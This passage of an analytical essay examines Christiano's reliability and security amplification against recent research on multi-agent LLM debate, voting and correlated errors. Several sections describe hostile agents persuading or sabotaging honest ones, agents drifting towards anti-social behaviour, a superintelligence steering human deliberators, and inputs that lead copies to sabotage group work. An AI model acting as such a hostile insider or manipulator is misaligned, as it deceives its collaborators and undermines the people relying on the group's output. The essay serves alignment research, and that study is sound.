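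Agents may also fail to adopt the best plan after hearing it. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave one member of a four-agent team all the relevant expertise on tasks such as ranking survival equipment. Teams did substantially worse than the expert alone, even when the prompt named the expert and urged the others to defer. They tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's. A compromise ranking loses some accuracy, but a bridge built from a compromise between three designs might collapse.

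The evidence on arbitration is more encouraging. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arranged several agents' written reasoning as a tree and had an auditor model compare the arguments at the points where they diverged. When the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the auditor recovered the right answer 65% of the time on GSM8K and 82% of the time on AMC, a set of competition maths problems. A majority vote would, by definition, get all of these wrong. But the auditor had written reasoning to compare and had been trained on examples with known answers, and an arbiter of unstated plans would have neither advantage.

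A shared state can also spread an error to everyone. *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking* (2026) finds that mistakes from one round of discussion mislead agents in the next, and argues mathematically that filtering them out helps more reliably than adding agents. The engineers would therefore need to check their shared design before relying on it.

### Balanced abilities

Christiano also assumed that all the agents have roughly equal abilities. A group of three contains at least one bad agent with probability about 3ε. The group may reject that agent's proposal, but the agent still votes on the other two proposals.

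Suppose both good agents make proposals that look sound, and each proposal has a small chance h of containing a flaw too subtle for either of them to notice. They approve both. If chance breaks the tie, the winner is flawed with probability h. A bad agent that can see the flaw will approve only the flawed proposal, which then wins by three approvals to two. The winner is now flawed whenever either proposal is, with probability

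1 − (1 − h)² = 2h − h².

For h = 2%, the risk rises from 2% to 3.96%. The effect is modest in a group of three and arises only when a bad agent is present. But adding good agents makes it worse if they all approve one another's proposals. With 27 proposals from good agents, there is a 42% chance that at least one is flawed, and one approval from the bad agent is enough to make a flawed proposal win.

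Equally able colleagues can prevent this. If both good agents see the flaw, they withhold their approval and the sound proposal wins by two to one. Weaker colleagues can't, because the proposals look equally good to them.

A much more capable agent may not need to be so subtle. If it can persuade both colleagues to approve its own bad proposal, the group fails whenever such an agent is present. At ε = 1%, the group would fail 2.97% of the time, nearly three times as often as a single agent. Christiano gave the example of drawing a malicious superintelligence with probability ε and a friendly human otherwise. Two humans deliberating with a superintelligence would probably end up doing what it wanted, and he doubted that any scheme could work in that case.

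Agents from the same training procedure may well have similar general ability, but a hostile one can be better at persuasion. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) reports that a trained hostile insider cut honest agents' accuracy in debate from 68.9% to 25.4%. When the honest agents had trained against an earlier version of the insider, their accuracy fell only to 68.8%. Honest agents can apparently catch up by practising against similar attacks.

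A bad agent can also influence a group without winning the vote. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026), a minority of persistently biased agents shifted the opinions of neutral ones, who adopted the minority's rhetoric even more than its position.

### Groups with one hostile member

*Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing the balanced case. Three agents answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own, for five rounds in total. In some groups, one agent had instructions to argue confidently for a plausible wrong answer. This hostile agent ran the same model as the others, so it was no more capable than they were.

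The table gives the *flip rate*, which is how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on questions that every honest agent had first answered correctly. MATH-hard contains the harder problems from a MATH test set, and SciBench contains science problems. In the last column, an honest agent running a different model, gpt-oss-120b, replaces one of the two honest copies.

| Honest agents and task | No hostile agent | One hostile copy | One hostile copy and one honest gpt-oss-120b |
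|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, MATH-hard | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-hard | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, SciBench | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The first column covers three honest agents and the others only two, so the comparison isn't exact, but equal ability clearly didn't protect the Llama agents. GPT-4.1 resisted much better on the maths problems than on the science problems, so resistance depends on the task as well as the model.

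Nilayam and colleagues conclude that an honest agent from another model family acts as a defence. But gpt-oss-120b may be better at these problems than Llama-3.1-70B, and its own answers count towards the flip rate in the last column. The improvement therefore doesn't show that diversity itself protects a group.

They also tried gpt-oss-120b as the hostile agent. On MATH-hard, the two honest Llama agents grouped with it finished with 22% accuracy, compared with 42% for a group of three honest Llamas. When gpt-oss-120b was honest, the group's accuracy was 71%, including its own answers. The drop in accuracy was therefore much larger when the hostile agent was compared with an honest gpt-oss-120b than with a third Llama.

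Other experiments differ on how much damage one bad agent does. *MADBench* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which a single adversary in a three-agent debate lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points. Pappu and colleagues found that one agent instructed to sabotage a team of four did very little harm. They attribute this to the same tendency to compromise that led teams to give their experts too little weight, which may also limit the influence of a team's worst member.

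That result counts somewhat against Christiano's expectation that the most capable agent will dominate. On standard AI benchmarks, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member, so being more capable wasn't enough to gain influence. But those experts weren't trying to manipulate anyone, and the gap between two current language models is much smaller than the gap between a human and a superintelligence. The hostile agents in Nilayam and colleagues' experiments also gave answers that a good solver could check, and none of these experiments tests what happens when only the hostile agent can see a flaw.

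Christiano's calculation also assumes that an agent that starts out good stays good. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents with default settings drifted towards anti-social behaviour as they played three-player games. If discussion can have the same effect, more agents may be bad at the final vote than when they were drawn.

### Standing by a right answer

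The approval vote needs good agents to judge proposals on their merits, even under pressure to agree. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. The rate fell to 6.7% when the prompt asked them to reason first.

The models adopted the wrong answer 16.7% of the time when the prompt assigned the peers to the model's own group, compared with 7.6% when the peers belonged to another group. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green" had an effect. In Christiano's scheme all three agents come from the same source, so the other two would probably adopt a hostile agent's answers more often than an outsider's.

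A single correct ally did little to reduce the models' conformity, whereas in a classic experiment with people it cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. When the ally and the wrong majority both belonged to the model's own group, conformity was 16.4%, almost the same as without an ally. It rose to 21.4% when the ally came from the other group. This is a harder test than Christiano's, in which good agents normally outnumber bad ones, but the results suggest that models don't judge a correct answer purely on its merits.

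Mansuri and colleagues worked out when discussion can rescue a group that starts with a wrong majority. Suppose only a few agents are right. Each of them states the majority's answer with probability c, and then comes to accept it with probability a, so the group loses correct beliefs at a rate of ca. With probability 1 − c the agent speaks up, and each such dissent corrects beliefs at a net rate γ. The correct minority grows if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, or

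c < γ / (γ + a).

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, discussion can rescue the group only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. The formula requires each agent to see at least three others, so it doesn't apply directly to a group of three.

To test it, they ran hidden-profile tasks on nine models and compared each agent's public statements with its answers to a private query. The more a group's rate of withheld dissent exceeded its threshold, the less discussion improved on voting. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. Forcing every agent to side with the majority nearly eliminated the improvement. Forcing agents to speak up helped only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

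Turning reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. This seems to contradict Soffer and colleagues, but the models in their tasks could work out the answer alone, so reasoning helped them resist. In the hidden-profile tasks, most agents needed clues that others held, and reasoning made them more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private as well as in public.

### The cost in thinking time

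Ordinary redundancy triples the computation but leaves each calculation unchanged. In Christiano's scheme, discussion also takes time from each agent's own proposal. If the agents have an hour and talk for forty minutes, each proposal gets only twenty minutes' thought. The group may then be more reliable but less capable than one agent with the full hour, and capability amplification would have to make up the loss. A hostile agent avoids this trade-off because it can spend the whole hour on persuasion.

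Discussion may also bring no benefit. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models debate as agents updating their beliefs by counting their peers' answers. In this model, accuracy stays the same on average from round to round, because right and wrong answers spread equally easily. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a theory that gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. Debate raises accuracy on average only if good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones, which is close to Christiano's hope that good agents can recognise good proposals.

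Measured gains are mostly small. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that more rounds of discussion before a vote slightly lowered accuracy on one question-answering benchmark, while more agents slightly raised it. Yang and colleagues report a larger benefit with small models. Debate followed by a vote averaged 56.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 53.2% for a vote among separate answers. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, AMC, and debate did slightly worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

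*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of discussion from that of extra thinking. Three copies of a model answered a question, then spent three rounds either debating or reconsidering alone. Debate beat a majority vote on the first answers by 1.2 percentage points for two models and by an inconclusive 0.5 points for a third. It clearly beat solitary reconsideration for only one model, whose accuracy fell when its copies reconsidered alone.

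Debate also made all three copies agree on a wrong answer more often than reconsidering alone did, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Many agents seem to have changed their minds without working through the arguments. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the answer changes in debate were predictable before the agent had written any reasoning, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone.

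The models also gave more weight to a peer the prompt described as having a good track record. That is reasonable if agents only make honest mistakes, but a hostile agent could earn such a record by answering correctly until an important decision.

A final vote is also less effective at correcting errors when the agents have influenced one another. Batra and colleagues used the formula 3/(1 + 2r) to estimate how many independent voters would correct errors as well as the three copies did, where r is the correlation between one copy being right and another being right. On questions where the copies had initially disagreed, they were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when they reconsidered alone.

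## Shared errors that more votes cannot remove

Copies of an agent can make the same mistakes without communicating, because they had the same training and read the same question. Whatever misleads one copy is likely to mislead the others. This limits *self-consistency*, a now routine technique that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, in which a language model reasons its way to an answer several times and the most common answer is chosen. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) calls it the standard approach for competition mathematics. It raises scores, but the gains usually fall well short of what Condorcet's theorem seems to predict.

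### Average accuracy and accuracy on each question

Suppose a model answers questions with two options. On 70% of the questions, each copy is right 90% of the time. On the other 30%, each copy is right only 30% of the time. A single copy scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72%. The table shows how the score changes as more copies vote, assuming that their errors on any one question are independent.

| Votes | Accuracy on the easy 70% | Accuracy on the hard 30% | Overall accuracy |
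|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 21.6% | 74.5% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 16.3% | 74.3% |
| 11 | nearly 100% | 7.8% | 72.3% |
| 25 | nearly 100% | 1.7% | 70.5% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

The system is more accurate with three votes than with a single copy, but with twenty-five it is less accurate than a single copy. Most of the gain on easy questions comes from the first few votes, while accuracy on hard questions keeps falling as votes are added. Someone who tried three copies and saw an improvement would therefore be wrong to assume that twenty-five would work better still.

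Because a large plurality vote settles on the model's most common answer to each question, the accuracy of an unlimited vote is

π = the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one,

leaving aside exact ties. With two options, these are the questions on which p is above one half. Voting adds 1 − p to the accuracy on each of them and subtracts p on each of the rest. In the example, it adds 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 points and subtracts 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 points, for a net loss of 2.

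Average accuracy is a poor guide to π. A model that averages 72% could have a limit of 100% if it is right slightly more than half the time on its worst questions, or about 44% if it is always right on 44% of questions and right slightly less than half the time on the rest. To tell these cases apart, a builder has to ask the model the same questions many times and compare its answers with an answer key.

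### The objection under Christiano's post

A reader commenting on Christiano's post on reliability amplification objected that the scheme makes failure even more likely on questions where the agent is already very likely to fail. Christiano replied that a benign policy has to be benign on all inputs, so such failures fall under security amplification.

The reader had noticed this too, but found it strange that reliability amplification would then protect against an agent whose motives go wrong as a whole, regardless of the input. The reader expected such a failure to come from a particular input, and thought that an agent given only inputs simple enough to be safe should never go wrong, which would leave no failure probability to reduce. The reader also suspected that if techniques for improving an agent's worst-case behaviour worked perfectly, nobody would need reliability amplification.

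With Christiano's reply, the definition still works, since it covers failures that depend on the luck of a training run. But reliability amplification then doesn't cover the failures that researchers can most easily observe in language models, because those failures depend heavily on the question.

### How many votes correlated copies are worth

Another reader pointed out that the scheme relies on independent results, so combining three identical agents doesn't help. A standard formula covers this extreme case and milder ones.

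Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a copy is right with probability p, its vote has variance p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between one copy being right and another being right, so that each pair of votes has covariance ρp(1 − p). The sum of N votes contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

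Independent votes would have variance p(1 − p)/N. The correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones, which is

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Eight votes at ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. A hundred are equivalent to about 3.3, and adding more cannot raise the number above 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3. If the agents are identical and always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and any number of votes is equivalent to one. Batra and colleagues applied the three-voter case of this formula to debating copies.

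The correlation doesn't require any contact between the copies. Fortuna and Bertalanič treat them as independent once the question is fixed, with a probability of success that varies from question to question. Two copies are then both right with a probability equal to the average of p². Subtracting the square of the average accuracy, p̄², leaves the variance of p across questions, so

ρ = Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)).

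ρ measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across the questions. It is 0 if every question is equally hard, and 1 if the model is always right on some questions and always wrong on the others.

The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it hides whether the votes are converging on the right answers. Compare the model from the table with a second one:

| | First model | Second model |
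|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 70%, right 90% of the time | 84%, right 84% of the time |
| Harder questions | 30%, right 30% of the time | 16%, right 9% of the time |
| Accuracy of one copy | 72% | 72% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Most independent votes it can be worth | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Accuracy of an unlimited vote | 70% | 84% |

The two models have the same average accuracy and the same correlation, but voting lowers the first model's accuracy by 2 points and raises the second's by 12. The effect depends on whether a model's accuracy on the hard questions is above or below one half, and by how much, which can't be determined from average accuracy and correlation.

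The correlation does limit how large the change can be in either direction. On a two-option question, an unlimited vote changes the accuracy by p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That is never more than 2p(1 − p), because the larger of the two is at least one half. Averaging 2p(1 − p) over all questions gives the bound that Fortuna and Bertalanič state:

|π − p̄| ≤ 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ).

For both models in the comparison, the bound is 25 points. As ρ approaches 1, it shrinks to nothing.

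Measured correlations are high. In the 13 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested, ρ averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 across models and tasks, so a typical team of any size was worth less than 1.3 independent votes. They estimated how often each model gave each answer to each question and used these estimates to predict the accuracy of votes among up to 30 copies. Across 650 combinations of model, task and team size, the predictions differed from the observed accuracy by 0.48 percentage points on average. The predicted accuracy with unlimited copies was only 0.4 to 1.2 points above that of a single copy, depending on the task.

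### Why better counting doesn't remove the floor

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proved that when errors are correlated in a certain way, even the best possible rule for combining votes has an error floor. The floor therefore applies to rules that weight votes unequally as well as to majority voting.

In their model, every question has a score made of two parts. One part is common to all the language models and reflects how hard the question is. The other is each model's private luck. Both follow a bell curve, and a model errs when its total falls below a threshold, set so that it errs with probability ε overall. Here ρ is the share of the variance that comes from the common part, which is not the same number as the correlation in the formula for effective votes. With unlimited models, the private luck averages out, so the majority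 is wrong whenever the common part alone is low enough. This happens with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. The formula assumes that ε is below one half.

In tests of 12 models on yes-or-no questions made from medical exams, ρ was about 0.7 to 0.8 for models from the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 for models from different families. For models that err 20% of the time, the formula gives an error floor of 16.6% at ρ = 0.75 and 10.5% at ρ = 0.45. These floors are best cases because they assume an unlimited supply of equally good and equally correlated models, and no builder has hundreds of equally good model families to choose from.

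### Separately built systems that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. A critical system can run several versions of a program and take a majority vote on their outputs, in the hope that programmers who work separately will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) and found that separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

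The broadest measurements of shared errors in language models come from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This avoids the problem with simpler comparisons, which make any two accurate models look alike because both are usually right.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
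|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance would predict. Two models on the Helm leaderboard, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

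In the Hugging Face data, sharing a company was associated with 6.6 points more agreement, and sharing an architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture. The models most worth including in a vote are therefore also the most likely to repeat one another's mistakes, so waiting for better models is unlikely to make the votes more independent.

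Models agreeing on wrong answers more often than chance doesn't prove that they learned their errors from the same data. Systems with nothing in common could choose the same wrong option because it looks plausible. The cause makes little difference to a vote, because the wrong answers are concentrated on one option either way.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested voting among more recent models. Fifteen models from different companies answered 305 four-option multiple-choice questions without internet access. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time, while a majority vote of all fifteen was right 84.3% of the time. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

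Majority voting across the fifteen models scored almost ten points above their average of 74.6% and beat all but the top four. It would have been a good choice for somebody who didn't know which models were best. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help because the models fail together is therefore too strong.

But shared errors still clearly make the vote less accurate. Fifteen independent voters who were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on 98% of questions. Equal voting also lowers accuracy, because Command R, which was right 57.7% of the time, counted as much as Gemini. If errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, the ideal weight for each model would be ln(3p/(1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy. Gemini would then get about 2.4 times the weight of Command R.

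At least one of the fifteen models chose the right option on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group "knows" the answer, but fifteen random guesses among four options would include the right one 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore not evidence that the group has knowledge that a better way of counting votes could recover.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Among the ten hardest, two asked about a resolution whose text the models had not received, one depended on a 2024 court ruling that probably came after their training, and one contained an answer option that gave the same figure as both thirty per cent and 10%. Adding a sixteenth model wouldn't help with any of these, but supplying the missing documents might.

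### Repeating a verifier

Checking answers can succeed where voting on them fails, as with the software patches and maths problems described earlier. But repeating the check on a fixed number of answers has the same limit as adding votes, because repetition cannot remove errors that the checks share.

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, considers a checker that makes random errors but has a clear tendency on every submission. It accepts each one either at least two thirds of the time or at most one third of the time, and never anything in between. If a majority of N independent runs decides, the chance of a verdict that goes against the checker's own tendency is at most

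exp(−N/18).

This is Hoeffding's bound again, since a probability of two thirds is 1/6 away from one half and 2N(1/6)² = N/18. Repetition makes the checker more consistent but doesn't change which submissions it tends to accept.

In one of Lu's examples, a program should return an item from a list of three, or a default value if the requested position is outside the list. A faulty repair handles positions that are too high but not negative ones. It passes because the checker tries only positions 0, 2, 3 and 4. If the checker is noisy and reports the result of its tests correctly 75% of the time, it accepts the faulty repair 75% of the time. A majority vote of three runs accepts it 84% of the time, and with more runs this approaches 100%. Adding position −1 to the tests would expose the fault.

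The rule for combining the runs also matters. If a bad submission passes a single check a quarter of the time, a rule that requires a majority of three checks accepts it 10 times in 64, while a rule that requires only one pass in three accepts it 37 times in 64. Resubmitting bad work until it passes has the same effect as the second rule, even though each check is unchanged.

Lu's guarantee needs independent runs and a clear tendency on every submission, and repeated calls to a language model judge may provide neither. The judge may also share the mistakes of the model it judges. Kim and colleagues had each leading model mark the others' answers by comparing them with its own. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overestimate tended to be larger for models from the judge's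 own company.

### Which differences between voters help

Voters share errors because they resemble one another, so the obvious remedy is to make them differ. How well the evidence supports this remedy depends a great deal on what differs between them.

The easiest way to lower the correlation between copies of a model is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.2 to 1.0 for one model, Qwen2.5-7B. The correlation between copies fell, and the chance that at least one of thirty copies would be right rose. The vote's accuracy did not change, because the extra variety was spread over wrong answers. Lower correlation improves a vote only if it makes the right answer the most common one on more questions.

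Another inexpensive method is to give each copy different instructions. Nitarach tried this in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. The model, gpt-oss-120b, made eight attempts at each problem, and a weighted vote chose the answer. In 21 runs with identical instructions, it solved 39.3 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then told some copies to start with small cases, some to work backwards, and some to classify the problem before solving it. With three different mixtures of these instructions, the model solved 40, 40 and 38 problems.

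The experiment shows no reliable gain or loss from more diversity, although Nitarach concludes that it makes performance worse. Each mixture was run only once, and a result of 38 or 40 is well within the range of 34 to 42 seen across identical runs. Another test in the same study shows the danger of trusting a single run. With instructions to begin by writing code, 41 problems were solved the first time, then 38 and 34.

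The explanation offered for the result is also unsound. Nitarach estimated the correlation between attempts on each problem and found it negative in all 19 cases, which would mean that the attempts were already as varied as anyone could wish. But the estimate uses the same few votes to work out both the accuracy and the correlation. With v right votes out of N, the formula

(v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − (v/N)²) / ((v/N)(1 − v/N))

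simplifies to −1/(N − 1), whatever v is. Eight attempts always give −0.143 and three always give −0.5, which are the values that Nitarach reports. The estimates therefore depend only on the number of attempts and contain no information about how the model's errors are related.

Changing the model made a much larger difference than changing the instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, also with eight attempts, solved 31 problems on average over three runs. Giving it 32 attempts lowered the score to 26, because the competition's time limit left less time for each attempt.

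Letting a model reason before it answers seems to help voting more than randomness does. Eleven of the models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested gave an answer first and an explanation afterwards, and moving from one copy to thirty changed their accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.0 points. The other two reasoned first regardless of the prompt, and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points. Their copies were also less correlated, with an average ρ of 0.66 instead of 0.81, plausibly because long calculations can go wrong in many different ways, while an immediate answer mostly reflects a fixed tendency in the model. But these two were different models from the other eleven, and stronger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

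Combining different model families reduces shared errors more clearly, though a vote may still not beat the best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič chose the best group of five models on half of the questions and tested it on the other half. The correlation between members was 0.37, and the vote scored 83.2%, 22 points above the members' average but below the strongest member's 86.8%. A vote among five smaller models beat their average by 7.8 points and fell 2.5 points short of the best one.

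Turkmen and colleagues did better by choosing each model for the new information it added and learning from past answers how to combine them. On the medical questions, the five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models, several of which came from OpenAI. Choosing only for accuracy and low overlap did worse, with errors levelling off at around 17.3%, because it added weak models too early. The gain of 0.7 points is small, and choosing the models and learning how to combine them both required thousands of questions with known answers. In one run, the best single model had an error rate of 16.9%, about the same as the five most accurate models together.

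Retraining on earlier mistakes, as in boosting, and discarding suspect replies, as in MAKER, can also reduce shared errors. Both methods change which answers reach the vote instead of adding more answers of the same kind.

Mixed families had their clearest success on numerical estimates, where the group averages its answers instead of voting. Fortuna and Bertalanič used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Averaging removes the part of the squared error that comes from random variation between a model's attempts, but not the part that comes from the model's consistent tendency to guess too high or too low on a particular question. The consistent part made up about 87% of the error, so averaging even unlimited copies of one model could remove only about 13%.

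Combining estimates from five models from different developers gave an error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, 26% below the average member's 1.95 and also below the best member's 1.80. If one model guesses ten times too high and another ten times too low, their geometric mean is exactly right, whereas a vote between two wrong answers still gives a wrong answer. Averaging cancels errors only when they point in different directions. On 31.5% of the problems, every model tested erred in the same direction. Some of those problems had implausible official answers, but among problems whose answers seemed sound, the share was still 19.1%.

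## Inputs that always cause failure: security amplification and debate

Reliability amplification raises an agent's chance of success on a fixed input. On some inputs, nearly every copy of the agent fails. Christiano left these to security amplification, which aims to make them harder to find.

Christiano used himself as an example. Suppose that one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to cause destruction. A group of his copies will rarely contain more than one member in that state, so the others can limit the damage. But suppose a clever argument would persuade him to sabotage the group's work whenever he heard it. If ten copies hear it, all ten will sabotage the work, so a vote among them won't help. He calls such an input an *attack*.

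### Measuring security by the difficulty of search

Christiano measures security by how hard it is to find an input that causes failure. If the search takes exponentially long, nobody is likely to come across such an input in practice. The share of all possible inputs that cause failure would be a misleading measure, because real inputs aren't random. Almost no random string of letters is an English sentence, so an agent that failed on every polite request in English would look nearly perfect by that measure.

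The search for inputs that cause failure needn't be malicious. Training that rewards human approval favours whatever people approve of, including things they approve of only because their judgement has failed. A model that imitates human judgement has the same weaknesses.

If one round of amplification multiplies the difficulty of finding a bad input, builders can repeat it, distilling after each round to keep the system fast. For example, if finding a bad input takes a million attempts at first and each round multiplies that number by ten, it takes a trillion attempts after six rounds.

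### Meta-execution

Christiano's proposed method, *meta-execution*, builds a machine out of copies of the agent so that no copy has to see the whole input. The copies exchange *messages*, short texts with pointers to other messages or agents. A copy can read a message's text but not what its pointers refer to. It can open a pointer, create a new agent, send a question to an agent and read the reply, or finish by sending its own reply. Each operation uses part of a fixed budget, and an agent that asks a question must give some of its budget to the agent it asks.

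Suppose somebody asks whether the 1918 flu helped to cause the Great Depression. The machine might handle the question like this:

1. The first agent sees only "What should the system answer to [1]?" and asks what kind of message [1] is.
2. Agents that each handle a few words work out the structure of the sentence. They reply that it asks whether [2] was a cause of [3].
3. The first agent asks when [2] began and when [3] began. The agent that opens [2] sees the words "the 1918 flu" and nothing else. It returns a pointer, [4], to the year, and another agent returns [5] for the Depression.
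4. A further agent compares [4] with [5] and reports that [4] is earlier.
5. The first agent goes on to ask how something like [2] could affect something like [3], and passes the parts of that question to more agents.

If the dates had been reversed, the first agent could have answered "no" without learning which two events the question was about.

To show how this might stop an attack, Christiano imagined an agent that fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a different copy handles each word of the input, no copy reads the whole phrase, even when an attacker includes it. The phrase could also turn up in the messages the copies write to one another, but they can vary their wording at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to force any particular phrase. If the phrase still appears occasionally, it does so by chance, so security amplification would have turned an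 input that always causes failure into one that only sometimes does. Reliability amplification can then reduce those failures by voting.

Other attacks are harder to divide, such as an argument that convinces an agent when it should not. The agent could evaluate the argument abstractly, by asking whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], and then check whether its own steps look sound. Christiano worried that some argument might pass every such check, including checks of the checks. Finding a successful attack would then be no harder than finding that argument, however many rounds of amplification were run. He couldn't think of a plausible example, though, and wasn't sure that such an argument should count as wrong.

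### What the argument requires

Christiano here calls an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates with the person it is talking to by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one corrigible agent, and k₀ the complexity of queries that nobody can divide further. If k_A is greater than k₀, a group of these agents can divide a query of complexity k_A into parts that are all too simple to be attacks. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than k_A, and a group made of such groups should be even harder to attack.

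For this to work, Christiano needs:

- a procedure for breaking queries down, which meta-execution is meant to provide
- a suitable measure of complexity
- a guarantee that every query above the base level k₀ breaks into strictly simpler ones
- a guarantee that every query below the base level is safe
- a group that stays corrigible if all its members do.

His measure of complexity starts from a person who invents queries at random, using a mixture of methods. If the person produces query Q with probability µ(Q), the complexity of Q is

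k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, a query that comes up once in a thousand attempts has a complexity of about 10 bits. The measure also reflects how hard Q is to find by random search, because it depends on the expected number of random queries before Q appears.

Half the time, the person invents a query by first thinking of a larger one and then picking one of the N smaller queries that arise in answering it. A subquery Q′ therefore has probability at least

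(sum of µ(Q) over all larger queries Q that lead to Q′) / 2N.

Suppose N is 16 and 1,024 equally likely questions all lead to the subquery "When did the 1918 flu begin?" The subquery is then at least 1,024/32 = 32 times as probable as any one of those questions, which makes it at least 5 bits simpler. But if only one question could lead to it, this route guarantees the subquery just 1/32 of that question's probability. Breaking a query down therefore has to discard enough information that the original question is hard to guess from a subquery. Christiano was confident that this wasn't the right definition of simplicity and expected somebody to find a better one.

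Testing can partly establish whether basic queries are safe. Christiano estimated that ten people who each invented a query every 30 seconds during working hours could produce about two million a year. Deliberately looking for attacks might find them ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. He therefore thought it feasible to check whether 100 million random queries include an attack on a careful, well-briefed person. He felt fairly safe at that level, which corresponds to a complexity of about 27 bits, but unsafe at 10^30 queries, or about 100 bits. He didn't know where in between attacks would begin.

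The system loses some abilities by working with such small pieces. A good translator often needs to see a whole sentence and can't explain how she translates it, so a system that never shows anyone the whole sentence will translate worse. After enough rounds, it might have no knowledge of French and have to use a dictionary. Christiano described the result as an impoverished overseer who can respond only to the billion most common queries. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still reason about anything, perhaps by learning to use outside experts safely, but he had no proof.

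### Harmless parts, harmful whole

The last requirement on the list may be the hardest to meet. One critic pointed out that meta-execution can carry out any computation, so an input could describe a harmful program and lead the system to run it, with each agent performing a step that is harmless on its own. Hackers already do something similar when they chain together fragments of a program's own legitimate code. Limiting what each agent sees could make this worse, because no agent could notice what the whole system was doing.

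Christiano accepted that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible. In his example, one agent asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions seem sensible, but together they produce a system that pursues a fixed description instead of cooperating with the user. He thought the people in the scheme would need good sense and an understanding of which kinds of optimisation have this effect. He also worried that certain patterns of behaviour could spread through a group and become powerful agents themselves, but he expected that applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups would probably solve this.

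His reply doesn't yet answer the objection, because it depends on a theory that he said still had to be worked out. He also conceded that security amplification removes only weaknesses that come from the human. Distillation can introduce new ones, and some models may be unable to learn a secure policy at all. In a later note, he wrote that meta-execution clearly can't work on its own, although he still found the basic approach plausible.

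### Errors that nobody can locate

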